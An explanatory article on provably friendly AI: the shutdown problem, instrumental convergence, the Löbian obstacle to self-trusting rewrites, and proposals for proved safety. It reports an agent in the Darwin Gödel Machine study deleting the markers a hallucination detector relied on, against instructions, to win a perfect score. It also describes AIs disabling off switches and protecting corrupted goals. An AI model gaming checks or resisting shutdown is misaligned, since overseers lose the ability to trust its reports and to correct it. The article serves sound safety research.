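# Provably friendly AI and the limits of self-shutdown

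## Friendly AI, proof, and the joke about the machine that switches itself off

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable artificial intelligence that reliably acts for the good of humanity. Some researchers hoped to prove mathematically, before anyone switched such a system on, that it was benevolent and would stay so. According to a standing joke, the only AI sure to be provably friendly is one that switches itself off. The idea has since led to serious work, including several proposals to make shutdown the machine's own goal.

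Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, described the aim as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The Singularity Institute, a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the near-book-length text. It required Friendliness to hold in a system that might quickly improve itself far past the human level. Designers could not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because those safeguards would fail in the long run, and to be cautious they had to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. The harm from a failure had no upper limit. A proof is appealing under those conditions because testing is a weak safeguard when the failure that matters may come only once, after the system has outgrown whatever its makers tested.

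It was much less clear what the proof should establish. Yudkowsky used the term for outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, not for a particular mechanism such as a copy of the human instincts for friendship. He expected twenty futurists to give twenty different accounts of that behaviour. He offered a short summary, the elimination of "involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but warned that the phrase would make sense to other people and not to an early AI.

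### Agents, goals and proofs

In this literature, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to achieve a goal. A computer that reads the traffic detectors at a crossroads and sets the signals is an agent in this sense, and it need not be conscious. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. If the crossroads computer's utility for a year is minus the number of accidents, a signal plan that averages two accidents a year scores higher than one that averages five.

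A specification is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. For the crossroads, it might be that the two signals never show green at the same time. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking the proof, that a system meets its specification. Two signals with three colours each make nine combinations, of which the specification forbids one. The proof shows that the program starts in an allowed combination and that no step leads from an allowed combination to the forbidden one. The forbidden combination therefore never occurs, however long the signals run, whereas a week of testing shows only that it did not occur that week. The proof covers only what is in the specification and the model of the machine, so it does not rule out a wiring fault or a driver running a red light.

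Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will want the same means, such as staying switched on. The usual example is domestic. As Arbital's *Shutdown problem*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, points out, even the goal of bringing the user coffee implies avoiding shutdown. Suppose a robot's utility function gives 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not, and there is one chance in ten that somebody will switch the robot off on the way. If the robot leaves its switch alone, its expected utility is 0.9. If it can disable the switch beforehand at no cost, its expected utility is 1. Nobody wrote a wish to survive into that function, yet disabling the switch comes out ahead. Yudkowsky's text has a grander case, a sceptic's scenario in which an AI turns the whole Solar System into computing hardware to settle the Riemann Hypothesis. (That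 problem was open in 2001; mathematicians and AI systems proved it in November 2026.)

In a 1951 radio address that *The Off-Switch Game* quotes, Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". This safeguard may fail because a capable agent with almost any ordinary goal has a reason to disable the switch first.

### The joke and its relatives

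The joke contradicts that expectation. After years of work, a team proves that its AI is friendly. The team switches the AI on, and the AI switches itself off. The joke's author is unknown.

Its best-known relative is a little box with a switch, from which a hand emerges to turn the switch off again. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought up ten or twenty gadgets during the three or four weeks Minsky spent with Shannon at Bell Labs. In *Making the most useless machine*, a recorded reminiscence, Minsky (2011) called the box perhaps the most stupid machine of all. Shannon had a machine shop and built one. The Technium's blog post *The (Unspeakable) Ultimate Machine* quotes Minsky as placing this in the summer of 1952. According to the post, the company made a number of copies for its executives and refused Minsky's request for a patent release.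 The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1958) wrote about the box for *Harper's* in *The ultimate machine*. In a passage from one of his books, which The Technium reprints, Clarke finds "something unspeakably sinister" in a machine that does nothing except switch itself off.

Computer security has a similar joke. Gene Spafford, a professor at Purdue University, remarked in 1989 that a computer is truly secure only when it is switched off, encased in concrete and kept behind lead-lined walls under armed guard, and that even then he had his doubts. Farrow (2014), in *Musings*, repeated the line in answer to whether secure systems will ever exist. A footnote in the book *Securing Java* lists similar measures, including a wiped hard disk and a hole full of concrete, and adds that a machine this secure is "also useless".

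Among people concerned with AI safety, the closest written version of the joke is in the comments on *The Friendly AI Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post invites readers to propose utility functions for a friendly AI, as exactly as they can, while others explain how a superhuman machine with that function would go hideously wrong. One reason to play was that somebody might find a design for which "the proof of Friendliness is within grasp". A commenter soon pointed out that a player could win trivially by rewarding the AI for staying completely inert, which would produce "an extremely expensive sentient rock". Another player suggested hidden safeguards, unknown to the AI, that would shut it down the moment it broke one. Somebody replied that this was like "ensuring friendliness by not plugging your AI in", because the AI would quickly stumble into a safeguard and stop.

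### The proof that a stopped machine passes

One can read the joke as a complaint about specifications. If "friendly" means only "never does harm", a machine that does nothing qualifies, and the proof is very short. The crossroads computer, for example, can hold both signals at red for ever and never show two greens. As long as drivers obey the signals, it also causes no accidents and so gets the highest score its utility function allows.

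Computer scientists can state exactly what has gone wrong by using Leslie Lamport's 1977 distinction between safety and liveness properties. A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, and a liveness property requires that some good thing eventually happens. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider made the distinction more precise in 1985. They treated a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, in which a program that has stopped repeats its last state. A property P is then the set of runs that comply with it.

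- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P. Once the two signals have both shown green, nothing that happens later undoes it.
- P is a liveness property if every finite beginning has at least one continuation in P. However long a car has waited at the crossroads, its green light may still come.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property in this sense is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. Any specification of this kind therefore consists of prohibitions and requirements, though it may have only one of the two.

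A program whose only instruction is to halt satisfies the specification "the program never harms a user". The proof has the same two parts as the one for the crossroads: the program has harmed nobody at the start, and it takes no steps afterward that could lead from a harmless state to a harmful one. The program fails if the specification also requires that "every request eventually gets a useful answer". If a request arrives at the fifth moment, there is no answer at the sixth moment or any later one. Somebody who only watched the machine could never be certain of this failure, because an answer might still come. But we can prove the failure from the program itself, because it has no instructions left to carry out.

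A program that does nothing can still violate a "safety" property in this technical sense. A requirement to answer within ten seconds is a safety property, since no later event can repair a late answer, and a halted program violates it. A ventilator that stops breaks the rule that the patient's oxygen must never fall below a given level. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm, and a machine that has switched itself off breaks the second part whenever it could have helped. A halted program is, however, sure to satisfy any list of prohibitions on its own actions. Yudkowsky discusses one such rule, a simplified Asimov law under which no AI may ever kill a human, and notes its strong instinctive appeal.

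It is hard to specify that a safe AI must also be useful. Arbital's *Safe but useless* considers a case between silence and full power, in which a superhuman AI is confined so strictly that its only output is a single bit reporting that a given theorem follows from the standard axioms of set theory. A separate program checks the proof before the bit goes out, so people could trust a "yes" even if they did not trust the AI. But the AI could still withhold a "yes" whenever that suited it, so the arrangement provides safety without guaranteeing liveness. Even a willing AI would not help much, because nobody knows how to do enough good with occasional certainty that a theorem is provable. Arbital compares the scheme to scissors so blunt that they cut only clay, and recommends a rock as the ideal mathematical model of a maximally safe, minimally useful agent.

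The same disagreement came up in *The Friendly AI Game* over an AI whose only task was to make one reasonably good cheesecake within a day. A critic put it in the same category as rocks, saying it was harmless only because its goal was minor. The proposer replied that a rock can't make a cheesecake, which is true but far from what Yudkowsky had in mind. Under the 2001 definition, a friendly AI must be beneficial as well as harmless, so a proof that it is harmless covers only half of the definition.

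### The machine that judges the world better off without it

The joke can also be about an AI that works exactly as its makers hoped. On this reading, the machine has good values and superhuman judgement, and it concludes from looking at the world that the kindest thing it can do is switch itself off.

Yudkowsky's account allows for a friendly AI to conclude that it should shut itself down, because which action is friendly depends on the facts. On an imaginary planet where rival parties fight over which side of the road to drive on, a perfectly friendly traffic controller would choose whichever side led to fewer accidents. A "truly perfect" friendly AI would take the friendly action even if all its programmers were wrong about what it was. If people would do better without a very powerful machine, perhaps because they would otherwise give up running their own affairs, or because a thief might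 use the machine for other ends, then stopping could be the friendly action. The AI would compare the expected utility of continuing to run with that of stopping, and the result would depend heavily on how sure it was of what people want.

This does not contradict instrumental convergence, which is about what helps achieve most goals, not all of them. The coffee robot protects its off switch because less coffee arrives when it is off. If a machine's goal is better achieved without the machine, the same reasoning favours switching itself off.

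The two readings require very different proofs. The proof for the program that only halts takes a few lines and involves no theory of human welfare. A proof for the benevolent machine would need a specification of the human good, on which Yudkowsky's twenty futurists would not agree, and then a demonstration that the machine's judgement tracks it. Watching the machine would not distinguish the cases, because a machine that has stopped looks the same whether it ran a single instruction, chose to shut down out of wisdom and modesty, or blew a fuse.

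### Four responses

The most ambitious response is to try to prove that an AI's goals will last. The proof would have to cover every rewrite of the AI's program and every system that the AI builds or turns itself into. It would not by itself show that the goals were good to begin with.

A more modest approach tries to prove limits on an AI's effects in the world, rather than anything about its motives. Its specifications mostly list things that must never happen, so it has to guard against a program that meets them simply by halting.

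Other proposals make shutdown the AI's goal. In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson grant that having no AI is the safest option, then propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, behind barriers that people remove once it has done useful work. The barriers, rather than the goal, make the AI do useful work. The post *Self-shutdown AI* describes a similar scheme, a box like Minsky's "except that we somehow profit from the lid opening". *Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire* adds a puzzle that the AI can solve to shut itself down before it becomes dangerous.

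The remaining approach gives the AI ordinary work and tries to make it accept shutdown. In Arbital's version, the AI safely suspends itself to disk when someone presses a button, and it neither objects to the button nor tries to prevent anyone from pressing it. For the coffee robot, the designer has to remove the 0.1 gain from disabling the switch. Removing too much is also a mistake, because a robot that did better when switched off would have a reason to get someone to press the button.

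## Proving that an AI will keep its goals as it rewrites itself

An AI that can write software can also rewrite its own, and each new version can do the same. Yudkowsky expected a friendly AI to rewrite itself a great many times as it went from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Little of the program its makers had inspected would remain at the end, so their work would matter only if each version passed the original goals on to the next. Yudkowsky wanted mathematical proof that each version would do this.

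### What "provable" meant

Critics often took "provably friendly AI" as a promise that a machine's good behaviour would be mathematically certain. The Singularity Institute, which by 2013 had become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected that reading in a blog post, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase, and the post's author had found no example of Yudkowsky using it. If Yudkowsky ever had, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would give people more confidence in the AI, rather than proofs of what it would do in the physical world.

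A reader later sent in several passages that might have caused the confusion, and MIRI added them to the post in 2014. In one, from 2008, Yudkowsky wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the phrase. In another from the same year, the proofs are about the AI's rewrites of itself. He imagined programmers who understood intelligence well enough to build a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and he saw no other way to aim precisely enough to end up with a friendly AI.

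The clearest passage, from a mailing list in 2005, compares an AI's rewrites to the design of a computer processor. No known algorithm working alone could prove a processor design correct within the age of the universe. But if people choose the lemmas, the intermediate results that divide a long proof into manageable parts, a computer can verify the whole proof. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could make proofs about its own rewrites manageable in the same way. He granted that this might be as hard as building an AI in the first place, which was already the plan.

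Yudkowsky valued proof because, if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. He did not consider proof certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent without anybody knowing. According to MIRI's slogan, a design that its makers had proved correct might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." MIRI did not expect to verify every part of an AI, and suggested that proofs might cover only the top layer of control. It also accepted that a proof can contain mistakes and that a formal definition of friendliness can leave out something important.

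### Why small risks add up

If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corrupting the AI's goals, independently of the others, then the chance that none of n rewrites corrupts them is 0.999ⁿ. For 10,000 rewrites, that is about 0.005%.

| Chance of error per rewrite | 100 clean rewrites | 10,000 clean rewrites | 1 billion clean rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
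| 1 in 1 million | 99.99% | 99% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 1 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 37% |

Yudkowsky spoke of a billion modifications. For an AI to have a 99% chance of keeping its goals through that many, the risk of failure per rewrite has to be below about one in 100 billion. Testing cannot establish a rate that low, because being reasonably sure of it would take roughly 300 billion trials without an error.

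Proof helps by making the errors depend on one another, so the AI runs the risk once instead of at every rewrite. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the axioms or the proof-checker are faulty, and that otherwise every approved rewrite is sound. The AI then has a 99.9% chance of keeping its goals, whether it rewrites itself 10,000 times or a billion times.

The argument assumes that the risk per rewrite does not fall quickly. If each rewrite carried half the risk of the one before, the risks would be 1 in 1,000, 1 in 2,000, 1 in 4,000 and so on, and their total would never exceed 1 in 500. An AI that gets better at checking its own work might manage this for a while, though nobody has shown that it would. The argument also assumes that nobody can undo an error. A later version can fix a slow sorting routine, but an AI with corrupted goals would have a reason to protect them, just as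 the coffee robot has a reason to disable its off switch.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had already described a theoretical algorithm that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a formal system can make statements about itself.

1. It starts with an ordinary program for acting in the world, which can be any existing learning method, and a second program that searches for proofs.
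2. The designer gives it a set of axioms. They describe how each instruction changes the hardware's memory, what is known about the environment, the machine's own initial program, and its utility function, which is typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life. The axioms also count the cost of computation, including the time spent looking for proofs.
3. The search program runs many short programs that generate proofs. They can add to a proof only through six instructions, such as "write down the next axiom" or "apply this rule of inference to these two lines", so a false step cannot get in.
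4. Each attempt pairs a candidate rewrite with a proof. The machine is looking for a proof that making this rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
5. When it finds one, it makes the rewrite. The new code can replace anything, including the search program.

The comparison in step 4 is strict because "leaving the program as it is" includes continuing the search. For example, a machine might have a million steps of computing time left, earn one point per task and need ten steps for each task. At that rate, it would earn 100,000 points. A rewrite that takes 1,000 steps to install and cuts each task to eight steps would raise the total to 124,875. But if the rewrite also deletes the search program, and the unchanged machine would find a way to do each task in five steps after another 200,000 steps of searching, waiting would earn about 180,000 points. A machine with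 true axioms would therefore not make the rewrite. Schmidhuber concluded that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, relative to its axioms, its resources and its original way of searching.

This comes close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a rewrite, because the machine judges every change by its present utility function. It would replace that function only if it could prove that the replacement served the old one better. But the machine keeps the goal exactly as written. In one of Schmidhuber's sample axioms, the total reward goes up by 3 whenever a certain two-digit input arrives. A machine with that axiom works to bring about that input, whatever its designer meant it to stand for.

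A Gödel machine also has to pass up any improvement that it can't prove is one, either because its axioms are too weak or because it runs out of time. Schmidhuber noted that in some contrived environments the machine would never prove anything useful, and so would never change. He replied that people can't do much about unprovable improvements either. In practice, though, engineers routinely adopt unproved improvements after testing them.

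### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a working system that makes changes to itself and measures the results instead of proving beforehand that the changes will help. They argued that such proofs are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For instance, giving a programming agent a new testing tool sounds useful, but a tool designed for one setting may confuse an agent in another.

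The system starts with one agent, a language model with surrounding code that gives it two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have had few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The new version goes into the archive if it runs and can still edit software. Only the code around the language model changes.

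After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python software, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved agent edited individual passages instead of overwriting whole files, and it made several attempts at a task and had a model choose the best. The improvements also carried over to another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the original code and 59.5% with the evolved code. When Zhang and colleagues kept the rewriting agent itself unchanged, progress soon levelled off.

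Two findings from the same work bear on what a test can guarantee. The first is that the system tested its Polyglot agents on only 50 tasks during the search, and the best one scored 38.0% on those but 30.7% on the full set. The second came from a separate run meant to stop the language model from making up the results of tools it had never used. Zhang and colleagues put hidden markers in the records of real tool use and checked whether the model copied them into its ordinary text. After only two rewrites in its lineage, one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the detector with nothing to find. It did this even though the team had told it to leave the markers alone and had hidden the checking code. Another agent scored 1.67 out of 2 by actually making up fewer results, so selecting the agent with the highest score would have favored the one that cheated over the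 one that improved.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that such failures can accumulate. The paper models an automatic gate that accepts or rejects each proposed rewrite. In general, no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. A gate can do so if there are only finitely many proposals and "improvement" means a higher score on tests of limited length. The paper then constructs a chain of rewrites in which every step raises the test score and lowers the true one. Suppose, for example, that each rewrite gains one point during the tests and loses two afterwards. After ten rewrites, the test score has risen by ten points and the true score has fallen by ten, even though every rewrite met the gate's standard.

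Researchers have nonetheless continued to rely on testing because it works. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine beyond programming and also lets the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its rewrites. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had agents compare their failures across tasks and compare their attempts at a task with those of unrelated agents. This raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%, again without changing the model itself. The paper includes a proof about how fast this kind of search improves in a simplified model, but the proof doesn't cover the resulting agents' goals.

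People can inspect 80 rewrites in a closed test environment, which is how Zhang and colleagues caught the cheat. Yudkowsky was worried about a much longer series of rewrites that nobody could check.

### Why an AI cannot simply trust its successor

In 2013, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff circulated a draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, about a problem for any AI that must prove a successor is safe before building it. Such an AI cannot prove the safety of a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but faster.

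The difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let S be a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Write □P for the statement "S proves P". According to Löb's theorem, S proves "if □P, then P" only when S already proves P. This is surprising because one would expect S to prove "if □P, then P" for every statement P, since it only expresses confidence that whatever S proves is true. The proof runs as follows.

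1. Assume that S proves "if □P, then P".
2. Using Gödel's method of self-reference, construct a sentence L that is equivalent to "if □L, then P".
3. If S proves L, it also proves □L, because checking a proof is a mechanical calculation. From L and □L it then derives P. S can carry out this argument about itself, so S proves "if □L, then □P".
4. Combining this with the assumption, S proves "if □L, then P".
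5. But that is what L amounts to, so S proves L, and therefore also □L.
6. From steps 4 and 5, S proves P.

If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then "if □P, then P" means that S never proves 0 = 1, that is, that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, S can prove its own consistency only if it also proves 0 = 1. This is Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

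Now suppose the crossroads computer could replace its program with a faster one. The old program takes an action only when S proves that the action will never lead to two green lights, and the new program follows the same rule with the same S. The old program can easily prove that the new one will act only on proofs in S. But to approve the new program, it must infer from "S proves this action is safe" that the action is safe, even for actions it has not examined. By Löb's theorem, it can do this only for actions that S can directly prove safe.

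The block applies even to an obviously bad action. S can prove that turning both lights green breaks the rule. To prove that the new program will never do this, the old program must show that S doesn't also contain a proof that the action is safe. S would contain both proofs only if it were inconsistent, so the old program would need to prove that S is consistent, which it can't do.

If the old program had to work out in advance everything the new one might do and approve each action separately, there would be no point in having a faster successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff required that an agent be able to trust a successor whose choices it cannot predict, a requirement they called the Vingean principle. MIRI's *New report* (2015) introduced a related paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions.

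A stronger formal system can prove that a weaker one's theorems are true. Let S₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let S₁ be S₀ plus the assumption that everything S₀ proves is true, let S₂ add the same assumption about S₁, and so on. A program that uses S₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉₉, and that successor can approve one that uses S₉₈. After 100 rewrites, the program uses S₀ and cannot approve another successor of this kind. A billion rewrites would need a billion levels at the start, and the latest and presumably most powerful versions would use the weakest systems.

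The successor might still behave correctly. If S is consistent, the old and new programs could both use it indefinitely without trouble. But an AI that demands proof would have to stop improving itself, give up some of its mathematics at each rewrite, or accept a successor on some basis other than proof.

### Attempts to get round the obstacle

The mathematician Paul Christiano suggested replacing proof with probability. An agent that cannot prove that its own reasoning is sound might still consider this highly probable, provided it could reason about its own probabilities without contradiction. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post by Yudkowsky, illustrates the problem with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If an agent assigns the sentence a probability below 30%, the sentence is true and the agent should assign it 100%, but if the agent assigns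 it 30% or more, the sentence is false and the agent should assign it 0%.

Under Christiano's proposal, the agent can know its own probabilities to any degree of precision but never exactly. In symbols, if a < P(φ) < b for a statement φ, then the agent is certain that a < P(φ) < b. The agent can then give the awkward sentence a probability of 30%. It thinks there is about a 30% chance that this probability is slightly below 30%, which would make the sentence true, and a 70% chance that it is slightly above. It is still certain that the probability is more than 29.99%.

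Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proved that such an assignment of probabilities exists, after spending most of a week-long workshop proving that successive versions could not work. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Alfred Tarski's 1936 theorem that a sufficiently expressive formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. Yudkowsky thought the result was mathematically important but did not claim that it had removed the obstacle. The proof gave no way to compute the probabilities, and nobody had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use them.

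A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found another problem. Let G be the statement that the agent assigns G a probability below 10%. The agent can choose an option that is worth 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, or a second option that is always worth 5. If it assigns G a probability of 10%, the first option seems to be worth 9 on average. But Christiano's rules allow the agent to be practically certain that it will take the second option, and to believe that if it took the first, G would probably be true. The first option then looks worth less than 5, so the agent takes the second and never finds out that it was wrong. A self-modifying AI therefore needs more than coherent beliefs about itself to make good decisions.

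Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors introduced in 2016, addressed the problem of limited computation. It is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, including statements about its own probabilities, and revises these probabilities as it runs for longer. The probabilities behave like prices in a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. No efficient trading strategy with limited risk can make unlimited profits from these prices. As a result, the algorithm learns to recognise patterns in mathematics before it can prove them. It is far too slow for practical use, and because it is a theory of belief, it leaves open how an agent should choose its actions.

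Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) took up that question in *Understanding Trust*. They built on Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that Löb's theorem does not carry over to agents that reason with probabilities. They say that a set of properties "tiles", like a repeating pattern on a floor, if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before knowing which situation would arise.

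The simplest of their theorems concerns an agent that chooses its entire policy at once. If only outward behaviour affects how well the agent does, any policy that includes a self-modification has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without modifying anything, so the agent never strictly prefers the modification. Demski and colleagues found this result unsatisfying because a single decision covers everything and no version of the agent has to trust another.

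Another of their theorems covers an agent that makes choices one at a time without knowing what it will choose later. This is closer to the crossroads problem, but the theorem makes two strong assumptions: each self-modification changes only one future response, and the agent already knows how valuable its later choice will be. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. "Does not strictly prefer" is also a weak conclusion, since an agent that is indifferent to a change in its goals might still make it. They call the results mathematical sketches. They tried to base the results on logical induction, but a logical inductor's early beliefs are almost arbitrary, so they are a poor guide to what an agent should have committed to in advance.

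Work in 2026 has mostly settled for less than full trust. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as ruling out complete certification of a successor, and requires only approximate trust over a limited period. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the obstacle. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) follows earlier work by Andrew Critch and proves a version of Löb's theorem for such proofs from weaker assumptions. In that setting the theorem is useful, because it allows two copies of a program to cooperate when each will cooperate only after proving that the other does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists as an open problem how much longer the resulting proofs have to be.

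The proposal closest to Yudkowsky's original hope comes from the computer scientist Nada Amin. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in verification and language models makes it worth requiring every self-modification to come with a proof. These proofs would establish particular properties of a program, which can be much simpler than keeping a goal about human welfare. Löb's theorem still applies to a successor that is itself free to act on any proof it finds.

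### Early objections

In October 2010, before anyone had described the Löbian obstacle, Ben Goertzel attacked the demand for proof of safety in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010). He was building a general AI called OpenCog, which the institute had helped to fund, and had once held the title of director of research there. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the institute's belief that building advanced AI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Commenters on his blog had told him that going ahead with OpenCog was practically equivalent to killing everybody.

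Goertzel could find no careful argument for the belief, so he pieced one together from what he had heard and read. In his version, a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly to humans. Human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would soon go wrong. An AI that reached a certain level would probably improve itself so fast that nobody could intervene. Unless it had started from a provably friendly design, it would probably end up with no respect for people's right to exist. Goertzel found the point about random minds fairly plausible but was not persuaded by the rest. He expected AI to approach human-level intelligence gradually, which would leave time to learn from weaker systems.

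He also doubted that a proof was feasible, because nobody could turn "friendliness" into a precise goal and a proof about an ideal computer might not hold for a physical one. He also thought that any general intelligence running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He considered his own theoretical design, GOLEM, closer to provable safety than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computation to build.

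One can prove that a chess program will never make an illegal move without predicting which moves it will make, so unpredictability alone doesn't rule out a proof that an AI will keep its goals. The Vingean principle already assumes that nobody can predict what the successor will do. But a proof requires the program to be orderly enough for someone to trace the property through it, and Goertzel's doubts on this point have held up well. Zhang and colleagues gave up on proving even that fairly simple changes to a programming agent would make it better at its job.

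Goertzel's alternative was to build artificial toddlers, robot maids and other early systems, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and then decide on the next step. He added that delay also harms people, because advanced AI could cure diseases that are killing them now. MIRI only partly answered him in its 2013 post. It dropped the claim of certainty, which brought it close to his suggestion that "provably" might mean safe given assumptions that responsible people find reasonable, but it still claimed that unproved designs will fail. The remaining dispute depends on how fast an AI would improve. If people have time to inspect and correct each version, errors do not build up in the way that Yudkowsky feared. But if an AI rewrites itself thousands of times before anybody can react, studying the early systems will have taught their makers little about the one it becomes.

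Kaj Sotala and a co-author raised a more practical problem in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI’s plan*. As they understood it, the institute meant to develop a perfect theory and then build an AI from it before anyone else built one. They argued that a team free to use any imperfect method that worked would have a decisive lead. The finished AI would also depart from the theory, because real programs need shortcuts and compromises, so the proof would no longer apply to it. They preferred a strategy with a 40% chance of safety and a 40% chance of success to one with complete safety but a 10% chance of success. The first gives a 16% chance of a safe outcome, and the second gives 10%.

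They accepted that the long shot might be right if the first general AI were certain to improve itself explosively. But they did not think anyone knew that it would, and they argued that an intuitive estimate of 99% should usually be treated as 70%. They wanted safety measures for imperfect systems alongside the theory.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that they had misdescribed the project. He said it aimed to avoid a separate chance of failure at each self-modification, not to achieve perfect safety. Exact methods looked possible because the rewriting would happen on a computer chip, which is highly predictable. He thought a designer content with a 40% chance of success would never think the problem through far enough to notice that the real chance was close to zero.

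Other commenters proposed layering several imperfect safeguards so that a mistake in one would not be fatal. A critic replied that a superhuman AI would probably find a weakness they all shared. Yudkowsky accepted such safeguards as a fallback that might reveal a bad approach in time to abandon it. But he pointed out that an alarm that suspends the AI will survive the AI's rewrites only if the AI's own goals favor suspension when the alarm goes off. This is a form of the shutdown problem, which he called a hard open problem.

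His answer seriously challenges the idea that 40% is achievable, because it shows how such an estimate can be wrong by a huge margin. But it doesn't address the race, since a correct theory protects nobody if it arrives after somebody else's AI. The unproved systems did arrive first. The self-improving agents of 2025 and 2026 all run on language models with no proof about their goals.

### The answer today

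Yudkowsky and Soares now reject the demand that humanity wait for a proof that a superintelligence will be good, though critics long attributed that demand to them. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that such a proof is probably impossible even in principle. They quote Albert Einstein's remark that the laws of mathematics are not certain as far as they refer to reality. A proof about how an AI will behave may fail because it assumes something false about the world, as already happens with proofs about computer memory.

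This is compatible with what Yudkowsky wrote in 2005, because he was discussing proofs about rewrites, not outcomes. But its tone is very different from that of MIRI's slogan. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even if people could meet a standard of proof, doing so would probably not be worthwhile, because society is right to take some risks.

Yudkowsky and Soares now base their case against building superintelligence on how large they believe the danger is. They expect the drives of today's AI systems to be only loosely connected to what developers intended, because developers grow these systems instead of designing them. They think disaster is the normal result of this process, not an unlikely accident that a proof might rule out. They compare AI to a car heading for a cliff, and write that they are telling the driver to stop, not complaining about faulty seatbelts.

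## Proving limits on what an AI can do in the world

Other researchers also want a mathematical proof, but one that an AI's actions cannot cause particular kinds of harm, whatever its motives. For example, nobody would need to know whether an AI that designs DNA is benevolent if the machine that manufactures the DNA would never make smallpox, whoever placed the order.

A DNA synthesis machine receives a sequence of the letters A, C, G and T and builds the matching molecule. It is a useful test case because it already exists and its misuse could kill a great many people. Today's machines come with no proof about what they will make.

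### Hardware that runs only proved programs

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) starts from the fact that proofs can be very hard to find but are easy to check. One checker for ordinary mathematics is only 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. No AI, however clever, can get a correct checker to accept a proof of something false. People could therefore use the work of an AI they don't trust, provided the work comes with a proof.

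The main tool is proof-carrying code, which George Necula proposed in a 1998 thesis. It is software that comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a given specification. Producing it takes four steps:

1. Find an algorithm that does the job.
2. Write the specification.
3. Write code that meets the specification.
4. Prove that the code meets it.

Machine learning was already better than people at the first step for tasks such as translation. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted people to stay in charge of the second step, with AI helping them notice omissions. In 2023, they considered the last two steps the hard ones. People had completed both for a few systems, such as the operating-system core seL4, but only with enormous effort.

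They expected AI to make proofs much easier to find by breaking them into parts. Suppose a proof is a string of 40 binary symbols. There are about 1.1 trillion such strings to search. If an AI can split the problem into two independent proofs of 20 symbols each, it has only about 2.1 million strings to search.

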